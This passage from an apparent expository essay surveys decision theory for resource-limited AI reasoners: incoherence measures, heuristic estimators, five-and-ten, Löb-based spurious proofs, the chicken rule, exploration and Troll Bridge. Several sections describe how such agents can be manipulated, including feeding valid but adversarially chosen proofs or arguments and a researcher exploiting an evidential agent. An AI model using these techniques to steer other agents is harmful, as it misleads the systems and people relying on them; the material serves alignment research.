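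A machine can easily meet the poker player's requirement. It could pick out the few sentences that matter to a decision and build a table covering every combination of true and false, which has 32 entries for five sentences. For the choice that depends on N, the sentences would be "N is prime" and "N has a divisor other than 1 and itself". The simple model treats only the rules for "and", "or" and "not" as obvious, so the designer would have to add the fact that exactly one of these sentences is true. The two probabilities would then add up to 1 within that decision, and the agent's choice would no longer depend on which question it asked.

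But the theory does not determine whether the table should start from the answer of 0.7 for the first sentence or 0.5 for the second. It also does not make separate decisions agree. Suppose the agent considers the first sentence in one choice and the second in another, and uses the reasoner's answer each time. If it paid 69 cents for a dollar ticket on the first and later 49 cents for one on the second, it would be sure to lose 18 cents, even though each purchase maximised expected utility given the answer used for it.

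### Estimates from arguments short of proof

None of these standards includes a method for arriving at a sensible probability before a proof is available. Christiano took up this task in *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics* (2014), whose abstract the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in *New report* (2014). He suggests a tractable algorithm that assigns probabilities to sentences of first-order logic, the usual formal language of mathematics, and updates them on observations. The main difficulty, in his view, was to relax logical consistency enough for a reasoner with limited resources without losing useful inferences or the ability to learn correctly from evidence. Under such an algorithm, M can keep an intermediate probability as long as the relaxed constraints do not expose the contradiction. The risk, as with pseudo-distributions, is that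 answers can satisfy every constraint a reasoner has time to check and still describe nothing real.

*Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, 2022) approaches the problem through the informal arguments that mathematicians use when they lack a proof. It describes a hypothetical algorithm, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it and returns a best guess. The estimator starts by presuming that quantities are unrelated, so that the average of a product is the product of the averages, and revises its guess when an argument reveals a connection. The coin-toss model of Watson's thinking works in much the same way. M drops to 1/4 because the model treats M's two parts as independent, and reaches 0 when Watson has seen how they are related.

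Twin primes are a larger example. These are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. Near a large number *x*, about one number in ln *x* is prime. If "*n* is prime" and "*n* + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about 6,250 twin pairs below a million. But *n* + 2 is odd whenever *n* is, so both are odd half the time, whereas independence would make it a quarter. Correcting for this doubles the estimate to about 12,500. The chance that neither is divisible by 3 is 1/3, whereas independence would make it 4/9, so this correction multiplies the estimate by 3/4, to about 9,370. The correction for 5 brings it to about 8,780, and the corrections for all larger primes bring it to about 8,250, compared with the actual number of 8,169.

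This calculation proves nothing about the exact number of pairs, yet its estimate is within 1 per cent. An agent that had to bet on the number would do much better with this estimate than with a theorem prover that ran out of time. But if the agent stopped after the argument about odd and even numbers, it would be further from the truth than if it had considered no connection at all, even though that argument is correct. Someone could therefore mislead the agent by choosing which correct arguments to show it.

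A further paper, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, which Christiano, Neyman, Xu and two colleagues published in 2024, proposes that an estimator should be unable to predict its own errors. If it returns 12,500 but can tell from the same arguments that this is probably too high, it should have returned a lower number. In symbols, if G(Y | π) is the estimate of Y given the arguments π, then

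G(Y − G(Y | π) | π) = 0

They also want the estimator's present estimate to equal its guess about what it would say after seeing more arguments. Unlike Hacking's rules, this condition limits the answers even before there is a proof. But it can be hard to tell whether a particular estimator meets these conditions. An easier alternative would require only that errors average out to zero over a range of problems, but the 2024 paper describes obstacles to that too. Nobody has yet produced a general estimator with all the properties they want.

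It is also unclear how often a suitable argument exists. In 2025 Neyman and others at the Alignment Research Center stated a conjecture about random reversible circuits, which map strings of 3*n* bits to strings of the same length and never give two inputs the same output. About 2ⁿ of the inputs that end in *n* zeros should have outputs that also end in *n* zeros, so a circuit with no such input is very unlikely to arise by chance. The conjecture says that every circuit with no such input has a short explanation that a fast program can check, and that for 99 per cent of random circuits the program would reject every explanation. If the conjecture is false, some striking facts about programs have no short explanation that can be checked this way, and an estimator that relied on such explanations could be confidently wrong about them.

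## How much inconsistency expected-utility choice can bear

In 2011 Christiano asked how inconsistent a reasoner's answers could be before using them with UDT stopped making sense. Since any limited reasoner contradicts the laws of probability somewhere, an agent that insisted on full consistency could never act. But many contradictions don't change the agent's choice, and simple arithmetic bounds how much expected utility the agent can lose from the others.

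### Three ways to choose badly

Let φ and ψ be equivalent mathematical statements. The reasoner has not noticed the equivalence and assigns probability 0.6 to φ and 0.4 to ψ. The agent can take 50 for certain or a gamble that pays 100 if the statement named in the offer is true. If the offer names φ, the gamble is worth 60 and the agent takes it. If the offer names ψ, the gamble is worth 40 and the agent takes the 50. As with the number N, the agent's choice depends on the wording.

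This contradiction changes the agent's choice only when the sure amount is between 40 and 60. The agent would turn down a sure 30 and accept a sure 70 under either wording.

The same two answers also permit a sure loss. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the statement on it is true. The agent is willing to buy a ticket on φ for 0.6 and sell one on ψ for 0.4. If it does both, it spends 0.2 more than it receives. Either both tickets pay, and the agent collects 1 on φ and pays out 1 on ψ, or neither does. It loses 0.2 in both cases, and an opponent can repeat the trades as long as the answers stay the same.

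Answers for the outcomes of a single action can also fail to add up to 1. Suppose action *a* leads to a utility of either 10 or 0, and the reasoner gives each a probability of 0.6. Action *b* certainly leads to 7.

| | Original utilities | 10 added to every utility |
|---|---|---|
| Action *a* | 0.6 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 6 | 0.6 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 18 |
| Action *b* | 1 × 7 = 7 | 1 × 17 = 17 |

The agent chooses *b* on the original scale and *a* on the new one. The zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, so moving it should not change the choice. It does here because the probability answers for *a* add up to 1.2, so each unit added to the utilities raises the value of *a* by 1.2 and the value of *b* by only 1. The value of *a* exceeds that of *b* when more than 5 is added to each utility.

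Dividing the answers for *a* by their sum gives 0.5 and 0.5. Action *a* is then worth 5, or 15 on the new scale, and loses to *b* on both. The agent could instead keep the 0.6 for utility 10 and lower the other answer to 0.4, which makes *a* worth 6. If it keeps the 0.6 for utility 0 and lowers the other, *a* is worth 4. Action *b* wins in every case, so the agent need not decide which answer to trust. If *b* were worth 5.5, the choice would depend on that decision.

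### A bound on the loss

To say how bad a choice is, we need something to compare it with. Let Q be a reference distribution, meaning a coherent distribution that the designers would be content for the agent to act on. Write V for the expected utility that the agent computes for an action and V_Q for the action's expected utility under Q. Suppose that V and V_Q differ by at most δ for every available action. Then

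V_Q(chosen) ≥ V(chosen) − δ ≥ V(best) − δ ≥ V_Q(best) − 2δ

where "best" is the action with the highest V_Q. The outer steps use the assumption about δ, and the middle step holds because the agent chose the action with the highest V. So the chosen action is within 2δ of the best one by the standard of Q.

The factor of 2 is necessary. If two actions are worth 48 and 52 under Q and δ is 2, the agent may compute 50 for both, take the worse one and lose 4. If the agent computes a value for one action that is more than 2δ above the value of every other action, that action is also the best under Q.

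The size of δ depends on how far the answers are from Q and on how much is at stake. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes. It equals half the sum of the differences for the individual outcomes, ignoring signs. If the distance is *t*, we can turn one distribution into the other by moving a share *t* of the probability from some outcomes to others. Moving probability from the worst outcome to the best changes the average utility most, so

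δ ≤ *t* × (highest utility − lowest utility)

If Q gives φ probability 0.5, the answer of 0.6 is at distance 0.1. Since the prize is 100, the computed value of the gamble can be wrong by at most 10. Here it is wrong by exactly 10, because the computed value is 60 instead of 50.

This assumes that the answers for each action add up to 1. If they don't, the error also includes a term that grows as the zero of the utility scale moves, which is how *a* overtook *b*. The agent should rescale its answers to add up to 1 before using them. Christiano's rule also uses conditional probabilities, and dividing by a small number to compute them can magnify an error, so the conditional answers themselves must be close to Q.

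The total variation distance from Q can be large even when the error in each answer is small. Suppose an action has 1,000 possible outcomes, each with probability 0.001 under Q. The reasoner answers 0.002 for the best 500 and 0 for the rest. Each answer is off by only 0.001, and the answers add up to 1, but the total variation distance is 0.5. If the best 500 outcomes are each worth 100 and the others are worth 0, the agent computes an expected utility of 100, while the expected utility under Q is 50. Sums with this many terms are to be expected, because *Towards a New Decision Theory* sums over every combination of execution histories.

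A small distance from Q can also reverse a choice when the stakes are large. If an action might cause a disaster with a utility of −1,000,000, answering 0.0001 for the disaster's probability when Q gives it 0.0002 changes the action's expected utility by about 100. That is enough to reverse a choice between options with expected utilities of 60 and 70. If utilities have no upper or lower limit, no distance above zero rules out such a reversal.

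The bound also applies to one decision at a time. Suppose Q gives φ and ψ the same probability *q*. Under Q, the agent's expected loss is 0.6 − *q* from buying the ticket on φ and *q* − 0.4 from selling the one on ψ. These add up to the sure loss of 0.2 whatever *q* is. At *q* = 0.5, each trade has an expected loss of only 0.1, but an opponent can repeat the pair of trades and collect 0.2 each time.

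If Q assigns probability 1 to the axioms of arithmetic, it must assign "N is prime" a probability of 0 or 1, so an answer of 0.7 is at least 0.3 away from it. The bound is useful to a limited reasoner only if Q has to be coherent over just the few statements that bear on the decision, under rules the reasoner already accepts. Such a Q can assign "N is prime" a probability between 0 and 1.

No single number therefore answers Christiano's question. An agent can tolerate a contradiction if some acceptable Q is close enough to its answers, given the range of utilities and the lead of its favourite action. The designers can't always tell whether such a Q exists, because even checking whether any distribution fits a set of answers can be intractable. A contradiction they find shows only a minimum error. Since φ and ψ have the same probability under Q, at least one of the answers 0.6 and 0.4 is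 off by 0.1 or more, and both could be off by far more.

### Measuring incoherence

De Finetti classified sets of betting prices only as coherent or incoherent. A rate of incoherence measures how incoherent a set is by the sure loss relative to the size of the bets. *Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) compares several ways to define that size.

Suppose a reasoner will pay 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if A is true, and 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if A is false. An opponent who sells the reasoner both tickets collects 1.2 and pays out 1, so the opponent is sure to win 0.2.

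- Dividing by the total of the prizes gives a rate of 0.2/2 = 0.1.
- Dividing by the larger prize gives 0.2/1 = 0.2.
- Dividing by the most the reasoner could lose on each ticket, added together, gives 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17.

The opponent has to keep the bets in proportion, because the reasoner no longer loses for certain if one prize is 1.5 times the other or more. The opponent may also do better by ignoring some of the answers. If exactly one of three statements is true and the reasoner will pay 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7 for tickets on them, each with a prize of 1, selling all three wins 0.6, or 0.2 per unit of prize money. Selling only the last two wins at least 0.5, or 0.25 per unit.

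For mathematics, the choice of divisor makes a large difference. A £1 ticket on Moriarty's contradictory sentence M can never pay. If Watson buys it for a penny, he is certain to lose the whole penny, so dividing his certain loss by the most he could lose gives a rate of 1, the maximum. Buying it for 90 pence gives the same rate. Dividing by the £1 prize gives 0.01 for the first purchase and 0.9 for the second, which separates a slight mistake from a serious one. Anyone who follows Seidenfeld and colleagues in using such rates for uncertainty about mathematics will want to divide by the prize.

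A result in *Measures of incoherence* applies directly to expected utility. Suppose the reasoner has given its answers for the outcomes of a gamble and now names a price at which it will buy or sell the whole gamble. Schervish and colleagues' formula gives the prices that make the reasoner no more incoherent than it already was. If action *a* has outcomes with utilities 10 and 0, and the reasoner answers 0.6 for each, these are all the prices from 4 to 6, provided we measure incoherence relative to what the reasoner could lose. Adding 10 to both utilities changes the range to 14 to 16.

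The ends of the range are the values of *a* under the two repairs that each keep one of the answers. On the original scale, the raw sum of 6 is just inside the range. On the new scale, the raw sum is 18, which is above the range, so an agent that trades at that price exposes itself to a higher rate of loss than its answers for the outcomes did. Action *b* is above the range on both scales, at 7 on the original and 17 on the new. An agent could use such ranges to check whether a contradiction affects its choice, and spend time resolving it only if the ranges overlap.

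Another approach measures how far the answers are from the nearest coherent assignment. In *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, the philosopher Julia Staffel compares such distance measures with measures based on sure loss, and argues for one of each type. Distance measures fit the 2δ bound better, since the bound depends on how far the answers are from some Q. But the designers would not necessarily want the agent to act on the nearest coherent assignment.

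### What the agent gains by becoming more coherent

The Brier score, a standard measure of inaccuracy, adds up the squared differences between each answer and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). The answers 0.6 and 0.4 score 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 if φ and ψ are both true, and 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 if both are false. Changing both answers to 0.5 lowers the score to 0.50 in either case, so the reasoner becomes more accurate without learning anything about whether φ is true.

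In *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, De Bona and Staffel show that, for suitable measures, certain ways of reducing incoherence, such as moving straight towards the nearest coherent assignment, always improve accuracy in this way. They also point out that being less incoherent is not the same as being more accurate. Answers of 0.9 for both φ and ψ are consistent with each other, but if both statements are false they score 1.62, far worse than the inconsistent pair.

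An agent's probabilities can thus be close to a coherent distribution but far from the truth, and the agent's results depend on the truth. In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek notes that conspiracy theorists and expert forecasters may both have perfectly coherent probabilities. Neither group is open to a sure loss, but the forecasters' probabilities lead to better decisions.

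Reducing the possible sure loss can even lead to a worse choice. In Konek's example, a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, and someone gives probability 0.2 to heads and also 0.2 to tails. He must choose between two options:

| | Heads | Tails | Expected utility by the true chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

G is the better option. Someone who goes by his probability of heads picks G if that probability is below 1/3. This person therefore chooses well if he uses his 0.2 for heads, but he chooses F if he uses his 0.2 for tails, which implies a probability of 0.8 for heads. The nearest coherent assignment gives 0.5 to each side. Adopting it protects him from a sure loss, but he then chooses F whichever answer he uses. He would do better to keep 0.2 for heads and raise tails to 0.8. Raising tails only to 0.794 would still expose him to a small sure loss,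 but it would serve him at least as well as 0.5 and 0.5 in every choice between two options that depends on this coin.

This person knew which answer to raise only because he knew the chances. A limited reasoner that finds its answers for φ and ψ clash may not know which is better. For such cases, Konek proposes scoring answers by the choices they lead to, averaged over the decisions the agent might face. By any such score, for each incoherent assignment there is a coherent one that is guaranteed to do better.

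The gamble on φ illustrates the size of this improvement. Suppose the sure alternative is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100, and the offer is as likely to mention φ as ψ. An agent with the answer *p* gambles when the sure amount is below 100*p*. If φ is true, it should always gamble, and it misses out on an average of 50(1 − *p*)². If φ is false, it should never gamble, and it misses out on an average of 50*p*². Whether φ is true or false, the agent misses out on an average of 13 with answers of 0.6 and 0.4, compared with 12.5 when both answers are 0.5.

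Removing the contradiction therefore saves the agent 0.5 per decision, on a prize of 100. If φ is true and further computation raises both answers to 0.9, the average loss falls from 13 to 0.5. In this example, working out whether φ is true is worth up to 25 times as much as making the answers agree. But to make them agree, the agent only has to notice that φ and ψ are equivalent, which may take very little time, while it may be unable to work out whether φ is true.

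The guarantee covers an average over many decisions, and its details depend on which decisions the designers count and how much weight they give each one. A step that improves the average choice might not improve accuracy. Konek gives an example in which a reasoner assigns 0.9 to a statement and 0.2 to its negation. The example uses two standard scores, one for accuracy and one for choices, and no small step towards coherence is guaranteed to improve both.

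Coherence gained in this way may not last either. Boris Babic argues in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) that updating by Bayes's rule can make an incoherent agent more or less coherent, depending on the evidence. Suppose a reasoner gives 0.9 to "N is prime" and 0.3 to "N is composite", and updates each answer separately. It runs a test that reports "prime" for 80 per cent of primes and 20 per cent of composites. If the test reports "prime", the answers become about 0.97 and 0.10, and their sum falls from 1.2 to 1.07. If it reports "composite", they become about 0.69 and 0.63, and the sum rises to 1.32. Babic concludes that comparing incoherent agents by their degree of coherence makes their rationality depend too much on luck.

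### Does a sure loss need a cleverer opponent?

An opponent can collect 0.2 from the tickets on φ and ψ only if they know that the statements are equivalent. Hacking thought that a bettor is not at fault for losing to someone who knows more logic. Should a designer still worry about such losses?

Coherence over a few statements gives little protection against an opponent who knows more. Suppose the agent has corrected both answers to 0.5. An opponent who has proved φ false can sell it a ticket on φ for 0.5 and keep the money. The agent's only real defence is to refuse to bet with such opponents.

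An opponent can exploit a contradiction without being cleverer than the reasoner in general. It may have the same budget and have used it to compare φ with ψ instead of estimating how likely each is. It doesn't need to know whether φ is true. Some contradictions are obvious to anyone who can see the answers, such as a probability of 0.6 for both A and "not A". An opponent with a copy of the reasoner could search for contradictions like this by asking it thousands of pairs of questions.

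The loss from inconsistency is much smaller without an opponent. When the sure amounts came at random, the agent lost 0.5 per decision, on a prize of 100, from the contradiction between φ and ψ. An opponent who picks the offers can take 20 from each pair of trades at the same stakes. So a machine whose choices are set by nature can tolerate contradictions that would ruin one trading against other programs. Contradictions still affect its choices, however, because changes of wording and of utility scale reversed them without anyone trying to exploit it.

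### Repairing answers a few at a time

A reasoner can't remove all its contradictions, but it can work on a few answers at a time. *Local Inconsistency Resolution* (Samiei, Shakerinava and colleagues, 2026) presents a general algorithm for doing this. The algorithm stores probabilities in a network of tables that may disagree with one another, and each table has a weight for how much confidence it deserves. The weight works roughly like the number of independent reports that give the same probabilities.

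The algorithm needs a measure of how badly the tables disagree. For a candidate distribution μ and a table *p*, it uses the relative entropy

D(μ ‖ *p*) = Σ μ ln(μ / *p*)

which is 0 when the two match and grows as they move apart. The inconsistency of the network is the lowest weighted total of these terms that any single μ can achieve. (A fuller version also scores how well μ fits the network's causal structure.)

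Once the reasoner has noticed that φ and ψ are equivalent, it can treat 0.6 and 0.4 as two reports about one statement. With equal weights, the best compromise is 0.5, and the inconsistency is about 0.041. If the answer for φ has three times the weight of that for ψ, the best compromise is about 0.55. Elga and Rayo's theory left open which of two clashing answers an agent should start from. Weights settle this if the designers have some way to choose them. An answer based on fifty trial divisions, for example, might deserve more weight than one from a cruder method.

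This measure also gives an upper bound on δ. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between μ and *p* is at most √(D(μ ‖ *p*)/2). With equal weights, each answer contributes about 0.0204 to the inconsistency, so each is within about 0.101 of the compromise (the exact distance is 0.1). With a prize of 100, δ is at most about 10.1, measured against the compromise distribution. As before, this does not guarantee that the compromise is near the truth.

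In each round, the algorithm chooses which tables to attend to and which ones it may change. It then adjusts the changeable tables in the direction that most quickly reduces the inconsistency among the tables it attends to. If it attends to the answers for φ and ψ but may change only the one for ψ, it moves that answer to 0.6, given enough freedom to change it. A designer might hold an answer fixed in this way when it is a direct observation or comes from a proof.

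Samiei and colleagues warn that fixing one inconsistency can easily create others among answers the reasoner isn't considering. Suppose the reasoner had also answered 0.6 for "not ψ", which was consistent with 0.4 for ψ. Raising ψ to 0.6 makes the two answers add up to 1.2, the fault that made the choice between *a* and *b* depend on the utility scale. A later round could consider ψ and "not ψ" together, but that repair might create another inconsistency.

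Computing the inconsistency of a whole network is NP-hard in general, although it is manageable when the links between variables are close enough to a tree. Computing it for only part of the network is easier but underestimates the total. For the three programs that each had to differ from the other two, any two of the tables are consistent with each other, so an algorithm that looked at only two at a time would find no inconsistency to repair.

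An agent about to make a choice can naturally look for inconsistencies among the answers that enter its expected-utility sums. If there are only a few such answers, it can reconcile them quickly, and its choice no longer depends on whether the offer mentioned φ or ψ. If it then stores the new answers, an opponent can't sell it a ticket on φ for 0.6 and buy one on ψ from it for 0.4 the next day.

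## Probabilities conditional on one's own action

Christiano's rule requires an agent to answer how likely each utility is if its own program, agent(), returns *a*. This condition is false for every action the agent will not take, and an agent that can read its own code may be able to work that out in advance. Its answers can then lead it to the worse action even when they are consistent, or even provably true. This problem first appeared in agents that search for proofs.

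### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about the money. The world is as simple as it could be:

```
def world():
    if agent() == 10:
        return 10
    return 5
```

The agent searches for a proof of a statement of the form "agent() = 5 implies world() = *x*, and agent() = 10 implies world() = *y*", where *x* is greater than *y*. If it finds one it returns 5, and otherwise it returns 10. If the search runs long enough, it always succeeds and the agent returns 5, which is surprising because the code of world() shows that 10 is better.

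The reason is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove that S is true if S is provable in that system, then it can prove S. Let S be the statement "agent() = 5 implies world() = 5, and agent() = 10 implies world() = 0".

1. Suppose S has a proof.
2. The agent finds it. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent returns 5.
3. world() then returns 5, so the first half of S is true.
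4. agent() does not return 10, so the second half has a false premise and is true as well.
5. So if S has a proof, S is true. Steps 1 to 4 only trace what the two programs do, so the system can prove this too.
6. By Löb's theorem, S has a proof.
7. The agent finds it and returns 5.

Every step of the proof is correct. The agent turns down ten dollars because it has proved that taking them would yield nothing, but it could prove this only because it turns them down. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof.

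Slepnev's agent from 2010 avoids the trap in this world, because it finishes its search before it acts and the proof that ten dollars yield 10 is very short. An agent that acts on the first proof it finds would also be safe here if it tried short proofs first. But Slepnev points out in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* that the spurious proof can be the shorter one. Suppose world() runs a long calculation before it returns the 10. The proof that ten dollars yield 10 then has to follow the calculation, while the spurious proof can skip that branch and stays about as long as before.

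Slepnev's main example is an agent that receives a proof from outside, checks that it is valid, and takes the action the proof shows to be best. Someone who wants the agent to take the worse action can supply a program that looks only for proofs in favour of that action. By Löb's theorem, the program will find one, and the agent will accept it. Slepnev concludes that even a "mathematical intuition module" that returns only valid arguments can make an agent do anything. Relying on a limited reasoner could therefore be dangerous even if every answer it gives is correct.

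### Taking any action one proves one will not take

Nesov proposed a remedy, which Slepnev published in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. Before the agent looks for proofs about utilities, it looks for a proof that it will not take a particular action. If it finds such a proof, it takes that action immediately. People call this the chicken rule, or playing chicken with the universe.

If the axioms are true, the agent never uses the rule, because using it would make a proved statement false. But the rule still breaks the argument above at step 2. Returning 10 yields 10 according to the code of world() and 0 according to S, so a proof of S would give the agent a proof that it doesn't return 10. The rule would then make it return 10, and S would be false.

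Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, asks whether something milder would be enough. His agent has an oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given statement is provable. For each action, the agent goes through the possible utilities in a fixed order and keeps the first one that is provable. If the axioms imply that the agent will not take the ten dollars, every utility for that action is provable, so the agent keeps whichever comes first on its list. If that list starts with 0 and the list for taking the five dollars starts with 5, the agent takes the five.

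Suppose instead that every list starts with the highest possible utility. If the agent had proved that it would not take some action, that action would then look as good as any action could, and the agent would take an action it had proved it would not take. This cannot happen if its axioms are true. The ordering therefore has the same effect as the chicken rule, and Benson-Tilsen proves that no other ordering guarantees the best action whatever the true utilities are.

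He doesn't much like the result, because the agent deliberately sabotages its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent able to rewrite its own code would keep the rule. He sees a possible solution in a theory of reasoners that do not know every consequence of their beliefs, which Christiano's proposal also needed.

### When proofs become probabilities

If the agent is certain that it will not take *a*, the conditional probability P(*a* and *u*) / P(*a*) is 0/0, so the expected utility of *a* is undefined. A coherent agent that knows its own code is always certain which actions it will not take, because it is logically omniscient. A limited reasoner may not be certain, but it could still work out what the agent will do, particularly when the choice is easy.

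The chicken rule can be adapted to probabilities by having the agent take any action whose probability is 0. Benson-Tilsen warns that in a framework by Christiano and colleagues, the rule may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal, a number above 0 but below every positive fraction.

An ordinary small probability is bad enough. Suppose action *b* turns out either good or bad, and the reasoner answers 0.0001 for "*b* and good" and 0.0009 for "*b* and bad". Then

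P(good given *b*) = 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.0009) = 0.1

If the first answer is too high by 0.0005, the result is 0.0006 / 0.0015 = 0.4. If a good outcome has utility 100 and a bad one has utility 0, this error raises the expected utility of *b* from 10 to 40, which is more than a sure 30. An error of the same size in the other direction would leave no probability for a good outcome.

In general, if the correct conditional probability is *p* and the answer for "*b* and good" is too high by *e*, the result is too high by

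*e* × (1 − *p*) / (P(*b*) + *e*)

For an action with probability 0.5, the same error of 0.0005 would change 0.1 to only about 0.101. Sampling doesn't avoid the problem, because a reasoner that simulates 10,000 runs has to judge *b* by the about ten runs in which it occurs.

The error can also perpetuate itself. An agent that underrates *b* avoids it, which keeps the probability of *b* small and the estimates conditional on *b* poor. The agent also never sees what *b* would have led to.

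### Accurate answers that mislead

Better estimates would not be enough, because the conditional probability may be accurate and still be the wrong number to use. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and goes right only if a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits. Suppose left is worth 50. Going right is worth 100 to a working agent, but a damaged one that goes right does so much harm that the result is −1,000. If damage accounts for 99 of every 100 right turns, then

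EU(right) = 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × (−1,000) = −989

The agent goes left, even though it is undamaged and would get 100 by going right. Its choice also keeps deliberate right turns rare, so the 99 in 100 figure remains accurate.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) use a similar case in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* to argue that making an agent unsure of its own action does not solve the problem. The division by zero disappears, but the conditional probabilities still reflect what might cause the agent to act in a certain way, as well as what the action would bring about. An agent that chooses by these probabilities follows what philosophers call evidential decision theory, which treats the agent's own action as evidence about the world.

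In another of their examples, an honest researcher exploits this. A trading agent thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the agent would pay her $100 million on request. She sends the request, with a full explanation, only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. Once the agent has received the request, it can infer that there is no scandal if it pays, so it loses $100 million, and that there is a scandal if it refuses, so it loses $150 million. It therefore pays, although paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal.

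In this case the agent can avoid the problem by comparing paying with refusing before any request arrives. At that point, an agent that would pay expects to lose 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2 million, and one that would refuse expects to lose 0.6 million. An agent with Dai's design has no separate step for updating on what it observes, so it makes this earlier comparison and refuses. The design does not help in the cosmic ray case, where the agent has observed nothing.

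### Random exploration

One remedy is to make the agent sometimes act at random. If it does so one time in ten, picking between two actions with equal chance, each action has a probability of at least 0.05. With *p* at 0.1, the error of 0.0005 then raises the result to about 0.109 at most, and the agent also gains experience of both actions. The loss is modest when little is at stake. For example, an agent choosing between utilities of 60 and 70 loses 0.5 per decision on average. But acting at random is unacceptable if one of the actions is a disaster.

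Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices.

Their main objection is that an action taken at random can have different consequences from the same action taken routinely. Their example is an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read his source code. A single random theft may go unpredicted and unpunished, so theft looks profitable when the applicant explores. But if he were disposed to steal, he would not get the job.

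In Newcomb's problem, where the first box holds $1,000 and the second may hold $1 million, this can cost the agent about $900,000. Suppose the predictor runs a copy of the agent that explores one time in ten with its own coin tosses. While the agent normally takes only the second box, the copy does so 95 per cent of the time. Taking the second box is then worth $950,000 on average, and taking both, which the agent does only when exploring, is worth $951,000. The agent learns that taking both is better and switches. The copy switches too, which reduces the averages to $50,000 for the second box and $51,000 for both. Taking both is still worth $1,000 more, so the agent has no reason to switch back.

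If the agent and its copy used the same coin tosses, the agent would learn the right lesson. But the designers would have to find every copy and connect it to the same source of randomness. Nesov wanted the agent to discover such connections for itself.

### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge*, by Abram Demski, presents a problem that is harder for agents that reason about their own code. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge, for a utility of 10, or stay, for a utility of 0. If it crosses for a dumb reason, a troll underneath will blow up the bridge, and the utility will be −10.

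In the first version, the agent relies on proofs, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and the agent's axioms are inconsistent. The agent does not cross, which is understandable, since it cannot prove its own axioms consistent and cannot weigh risks. But Demski finds it strange that it *proves* that the bridge would blow up if the agent crossed.

An agent that uses probabilities ought to be able to risk crossing. If it thought there was a 1 per cent chance that it would be crossing for a dumb reason, crossing would have an expected utility of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. Demski's agent crosses if P(cross) = 0 and stays if P(stay) = 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because P(cross) = 0. Let T be the statement "if the agent crosses, the utility is −10".

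1. Suppose T has a proof, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of whatever has a proof, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying.
3. It therefore did not cross for the sake of expected utility. It must have crossed because P(cross) = 0.
4. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10.
5. So if T has a proof, T is true, and the agent's axioms can prove this. By Löb's theorem, T has a proof.
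6. The agent is certain of T and stays.

The sizes of the utilities make no difference. If the explosion reduced utility by only 0.000001, the agent would still refuse to cross, because it assigns probability 1 to the explosion.

This argument requires that the agent know its own code and the troll's, evaluate an action by adding "I take this action" to what it knows, as Christiano's rule does, and be certain of what it can prove. The agent must also have some way to cross without expecting a benefit, so that the troll can punish it for crossing that way. The chicken rule provides one such way, and exploration provides another. Demski connects the two through a series of similar rules: the agent takes an action if it has proved that it will not, if the action's probability is 0, if that probability is below some small number, or simply at random with that small probability. A version of the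 argument works for an agent that explores, if the troll also blows up the bridge on exploration rounds.

Commenters objected that the argument depends on arbitrary details, such as what the agent does in a tie. Demski replied that the troll can change its behaviour to match. If the agent crosses in a tie, the troll blows up the bridge in that case too.

A more serious objection for a limited reasoner is that step 2 may fail. T might have a proof that the reasoner has not found, and the reasoner could then still expect to benefit from crossing. If "has a proof" instead means "has a proof that the reasoner will find", the usual form of Löb's theorem no longer applies. Demski answers that a version of the theorem covers searches of limited length, but he concedes that it needs extra assumptions because a limited search may not find the right proof. A reasoner with a small enough budget may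 therefore cross safely. But the proof is short, so more computation could make the reasoner's choice worse. Demski claims, without giving the derivation, that an exploring agent with a logical inductor (a reasoner that keeps refining its probabilities) might cross for a long time, collecting 10 on each ordinary crossing, and then find the proof and stop.

An agent that learns purely by trial and error will cross if it starts out expecting a good result, though a troll that punishes exploration can otherwise keep it from learning to cross. Only an agent that reasons about itself is bound to become certain of the explosion.

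Some readers thought the agent was being sensible, because if it would cross only after a mistake, then crossing shows that it has made one. Demski largely grants this for the agent that requires proofs. For the probabilistic agent, which could have crossed as a calculated risk, he thinks the reasoning is circular. He compares it to the reasoning of a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces mate in four moves. She thinks that only bad players put their queen in danger and that a bad player would bungle the mate, so she had better not try. A commenter answered that a weak player may reasonably distrust a move that usually fails. Demski agreed, provided she has an independent reason to distrust it. In Troll Bridge the agent has none, because crossing looks dumb only on the assumption that it will turn out badly.

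### Stopping before the reasoning reaches the agent

Another commenter proposed that the agent stop thinking. It could tell itself that it is generally reasonable, cross, and never look for the proof. It might have a special action to abandon a line of thought, or return to its earlier beliefs after finding something harmful.

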